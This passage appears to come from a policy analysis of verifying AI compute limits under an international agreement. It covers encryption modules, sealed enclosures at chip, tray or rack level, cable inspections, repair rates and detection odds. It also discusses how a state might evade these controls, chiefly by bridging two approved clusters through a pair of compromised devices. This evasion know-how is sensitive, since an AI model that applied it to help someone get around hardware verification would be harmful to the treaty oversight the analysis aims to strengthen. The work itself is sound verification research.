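Even the slower routes matter, because the two clusters in the DiLoCo example needed only 1.3 Gb/s between them. A drive slot with four fifth-generation PCIe lanes carries 16 GB/s (128 Gb/s) each way, about 100 times as much.

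O'Gara and colleagues expect the route through the host to be slower than a direct link, and suggest adding delay on PCIe to discourage its use. The added delay would hinder ordinary training, in which chips wait for each other many times per second. It would hardly affect clusters that exchange updates every 83 minutes, so the design would also need a bandwidth cap.

An operator can't simply remove the storage and maintenance networks, because the cluster has to save its weights and technicians have to reach servers that have stopped responding. These networks often connect every server in a building, including servers in clusters that an agreement would keep apart.

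### Accelerators that refuse unknown chips

A cable that bypasses the module is useless if the accelerator itself exchanges data only with chips that have a valid key. The accelerator discards whatever arrives over the cable and sends nothing readable. One such chip at either end blocks the link, so an owner would have to defeat the protection at both ends.

The manufacturer would have to build this check into every port, including any that its engineers use for testing. The ports should stay off until the chip has a valid approval, so that a fault leaves them off. PCIe needs an exception for the host, with a cap on the unencrypted data that the chip sends back.

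Commercial customers are already paying for much of the circuitry, including the NVLink encryption in the Vera Rubin rack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI models, calls for accelerators that decrypt data internally and encrypt it again before the host can read it. A treaty could route data the same way, but the accelerators' owner could not be allowed to hold the keys.

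The main drawback is the time required, which Petrie and Aarne estimate at 3.7 to 7.9 years. Changing the leading designs would take one to four of those years, and the rest would be spent waiting for older chips to become useless for frontier development. Until then, an owner could build a cluster from older chips that accept data from anyone.

Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a census of existing AI chips, followed by retrofits where possible. They expect most of the chips to be easy to find, because a few companies own them and keep records for export controls. They think it would be hard to prove that no government has a secret data center.

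A mistake in the check could also affect every chip with the same design. According to Petrie and Aarne, a state that found one might develop a way around the check that worked on its entire fleet. The other parties would have to trust the manufacturer, whose engineers could leave a port open by accident or on a government's orders.

### Sealing the unencrypted wires

A secure enclosure requires less from the chip's designer. The accelerator can accept any data, as long as every wire that carries readable data stays inside the casing and every cable leaving it passes through a module.

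The module's makers still need a complete list of the accelerator's ports, drawings of the circuit board, and permission to change the connectors and cooling. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or coolant carry it away without letting tools in.

Sealed computers exist, but for much smaller jobs. Petrie and Aarne count four products, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American certification for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these products, although someone broke an older IBM device. The products' makers publish little about the protection, so it is hard for a rival state to judge. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the technologies that still need development.

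MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* puts the parts for a system of enclosures, sensors and radio jamming at less than 1% of the cluster's cost. The system also needs guards and unannounced inspections, which add to the expense. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that an extra cost of 1% to 2% is acceptable in typical cases, 5% if a regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level support.

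An enclosure fails if its designers overlooked a port, and one side could also plant a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie note that physical defenses are harder to check than software, because engineers can't prove mathematically that a casing is sound. They suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. A state could then trust its own layer, but every layer would make cooling and repairs harder.

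### Inspectors and the cables

Inspectors who check the wiring need the least help from the manufacturer. They mainly need a complete description of the ports. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes monitoring AI hardware with equipment that is mostly available already. Inspectors would confirm that the devices are correctly installed and wired, without examining the silicon in depth. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor the supply of approved cables, because someone could modify a slow cable to carry more data.

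A cluster of 16,000 H100s has 2,000 standard servers, each with eight fast network ports, so 16,000 cables connect the servers to switches. An inspector who took one minute to trace each of them would need 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, before looking at any cable between switches. O'Gara and colleagues point out that management software can already report how a cluster is connected, and inspectors could compare its reports with what they find. But the owner controls the software, so inspectors can use the reports only to guide their search.

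The wiring could change soon after an inspection, because a technician can plug in a cable within minutes. Cameras reduce this risk, but they can't show a change in a switch's settings. If two clusters share a switch, the owner could connect them without touching a cable. The inspectors would therefore have to require that clusters kept apart by the agreement share no equipment, even for storage or maintenance.

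Automatic monitoring also has gaps, because a tap on the links between racks misses the traffic inside each rack (Cankaya, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*). Inspectors would need another way to check that a rack contains only the declared chips.

### A chip, a tray or a rack

The size of an enclosure determines both how much traffic needs encryption and how often technicians have to open the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions.

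Even if all 466 were unexpected, that would be at most 363 hardware problems, or about seven per day:

16,000 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours ÷ 363 ≈ 57,000 GPU-hours per problem

This is close to the estimate by Cankaya and colleagues, which also draws on Meta's experience. The table applies the figure of 57,000 to enclosures of different sizes in a cluster of 16,000 GPUs. Newer hardware may fail more or less often than Meta's did.

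| Enclosure | GPUs inside | Average time between hardware problems | Number of enclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 6.5 years | 16,000 |
| Tray | 4 | 20 months | 4,000 |
| Rack | 72 | 33 days | 223 |

An enclosure around a single chip would rarely need opening. The manufacturer could seal it early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need specialized laboratory equipment to alter circuits inside the chip. However, every link leaving the chip, including NVLink, would need encryption. If the enclosure sat between the chip and its cooler, it would also have to be very thin and conduct heat well.

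A sealed tray could keep the standard dimensions, so operators could install it in existing racks. It would contain the host processors, which would put the GPUs' PCIe and NVLink-C2C connections inside the protected area. The NVLink connections would still leave through the back of the tray and need encryption. If one GPU failed, the operator would have to replace the whole tray, including three working GPUs, or send it to a repair center that both sides trusted.

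If the whole rack is sealed, NVLink traffic doesn't need to be encrypted because it all stays inside. For Rubin, the module would then have to encrypt up to 0.225 TB/s per GPU in each direction, less than a sixth of what NVLink carries. Three of the network cards advertised as encrypting at 800 Gb/s could handle that per GPU. Sealed racks may become more common anyway, since *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for shielded rack enclosures around systems that handle protected models.

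Repairs are the main difficulty with racks. At Meta's rate, a rack would have about 33 hardware problems in three years. A restart may fix some, and others may be in the network outside the rack. If one in five required a new GPU, the rack would lose about seven, or a tenth of its GPUs. Petrie and Aarne suggest building in spares and leaving failed chips in place, as solid-state drives do with worn-out memory.

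Spares would work better in NVIDIA's racks than in Google's TPU pods. NVIDIA's GPUs connect to central switches, so if one GPU fails, the others can continue without it. TPUs form a grid in which chips pass data to their neighbors, so a failed chip disrupts the routes other chips use. Even in an NVIDIA rack, a broken cooling pipe or power supply could force technicians to open the enclosure.

Inspectors could supervise each opening. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with Meta's failure rate would have about 42 hardware problems per day, so supervision would require a permanent staff. Opening a sealed rack would also expose 72 GPUs, and the inspectors would have to check that the technicians changed only the broken part.

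The boundary could also be the whole building. A FAR.AI talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes extending confidential computing to an entire data center, with verifiable access controls and tamper-evident cameras whose footage outsiders could view. Technicians could then repair hardware without breaking a seal. But a building-wide boundary doesn't separate clusters inside the building, so it can't limit their size by itself.

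### Two compromised devices

A single compromised device can connect its whole cluster to outside chips. Suppose an owner has two approved clusters of 10,000 accelerators, each with a working encryption module, and compromises one device in each cluster. As ordinary members, both devices receive the averaged gradients of their own clusters. They exchange these averages, and each distributes the combined result to its own cluster. All 20,000 accelerators are then training one model, even though the other 19,998 are untouched and communicate only with approved partners.

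O'Gara and colleagues warn that such a bridge could make evasion much cheaper than compromising every device. If defeating each device cost $1 million, defeating all 20,000 would cost $20 billion, but a bridge would require defeating only two, for $2 million. A state could afford to ruin many devices before it succeeded with two.

A bridge needs at least one compromised device in each cluster it joins. Joining 100,000 chips would therefore take at least ten compromised devices if the approved clusters had 10,000 chips each, and at least 100 if they had 1,000. A smaller maximum cluster size forces an evader to compromise more devices and also leaves each cluster less memory for a complete copy of the model.

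Random inspections become more effective for the same reason. Suppose inspectors examine a fraction *p* of all devices and always recognize tampering. If *n* devices are compromised, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Compromised devices | Chance if inspectors examine 1 in 1,000 | Chance if inspectors examine 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |

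Aarne and Petrie use the 63% figure for tests of newly made devices, where the concern is that a whole batch has a hidden flaw. Testing one device in 1,000 works reasonably well for that purpose but would almost certainly miss a bridge between two clusters.

Repeated visits help because a bridge has to keep working throughout the training run. If inspectors examined a new random sample of 5% of devices every week for 13 weeks, they would have about a 74% chance of finding at least one of two compromised devices. For the two clusters above, that means examining 1,000 devices per week. Inspectors could save effort by concentrating on the places where the clusters might connect. If the clusters were in separate buildings, the data would also have to leave each building by cable or radio.

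### Repairs, accomplices and suspicion

The inspections depend on tampering leaving visible traces. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but they think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's accelerators without anyone noticing. This gives little assurance against a bridge, which would require defeating the seals on only a few accelerators.

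Aarne and Petrie add several checks that don't depend on seals. Devices could log any time they spend without power, and the owner would have to explain each period. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction, so a state couldn't report a chip as broken and then use it elsewhere.

Frequent failures weaken these checks. A cluster with seven hardware problems per day has about 2,500 per year, and two power cuts made for tampering would be hard to tell from the rest. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that deterrence weakens if a state can dismiss suspicious signs as malfunctions. But if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The proposal is to test the system for common false alarms first and to agree on increasingly detailed investigations that end with a clear finding of error or intent.

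People might reveal a bridge that the hardware does not detect. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work as three separate layers of verification, and say that they need relatively little preparation. How well they would work is uncertain because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Fewer people need to tamper with devices to build a bridge, although the engineers running the joint training would probably know about it too. Intelligence agencies could look for AI researchers who suddenly change their behavior, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, or for companies that might be fronts for a secret project.

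Large groups can keep secrets, though. Dozens of Volkswagen employees helped make cars pass emissions tests they should have failed, and the company deceived regulators for years. Petrie and Aarne cite this case and expect that a state could use hundreds of specialists for a similar effort.

Nevertheless, they argue that the protection doesn't have to be perfect if most potential violators would lose more than they gain by evading it. They compare it with the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations less attractive through short-notice inspections. This is a poor example, because the convention has no routine inspections and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program after joining it. The argument still makes sense without the comparison, but it depends on how likely other states are to detect a violation and how they would respond. For a bridge between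 two large clusters, the chance of detection could be low and the gain high.

### Cheating in secret and leaving openly

A state that cheats in secret wants the others to keep complying, so detection would hurt it even if inspectors found only one broken seal. An enclosure that shows tampering may therefore be enough if inspectors look often and the other states respond. The cheating state can also make only changes that it can hide, so a small bridge would suit it better than rebuilding the network.

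Once a state openly leaves the agreement, seals and inspections no longer restrain it. It can expel the inspectors, lay cables wherever it likes and, in Petrie and Aarne's estimate, assign thousands of experts to defeating the modules. It could use accelerators that accept unencrypted data as soon as technicians had opened the casings, but if the accelerators reject unknown chips, it would first have to find a way around that check.

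The enclosure could permanently disable the accelerator when someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that would send a destructive voltage through the chip, which engineers might be able to add to existing designs. They also describe tiny one-time switches throughout the chip that would make it inoperable, but manufacturers would have to design these in from the start. Either method would make false alarms expensive. If one alarm disabled everything in a sealed rack, a faulty sensor could destroy 72 working GPUs.

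Approvals that expire would make the bridge much less useful to a state that leaves openly. While the modules keep working, two compromised devices can still join two clusters. But once the approvals expire and the authority refuses to renew them, every module closes its links. The state then has to defeat every module to restore its clusters, so the effort again grows with the amount of hardware.

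The size of the enclosures affects how long it would take to open them all. Suppose a state learns to open them without triggering the protection and has 20 workshops, each of which can open one enclosure per day. For 16,000 GPUs, it would need 800 days if every chip had its own enclosure, 200 days if every tray did, and 11 days if every rack did. A rack might take longer to open than a chip, but it would have to take about 70 times as long for the total time to be the same.

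The other states could use that time to respond. Aarne and Petrie model the decision to leave as a gamble on winning an AI race. Take a state that values winning 1.5 times as much as the current balance of power, and that would win 75% of the time if it left first. If losing is worth nothing, leaving has an expected value of:

0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125

Staying has a value of 1, so the state would leave. A 10% chance that the race ends in catastrophe reduces the value of leaving to about 1.01, and that value falls below 1 if the state considers catastrophe even slightly worse than losing. Aarne and Petrie likewise conclude that a perceived risk of around 10% could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. They acknowledge that the model is simplistic, and its result depends heavily on how much leaving first improves the odds.

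With nearly continuous verification, other states would notice an open departure almost immediately. The departing state might have only hours before they responded, and Aarne and Petrie consider it implausible at present that a state could gain a decisive advantage in that time. A hidden bridge could give it the months it needs for a complete training run.
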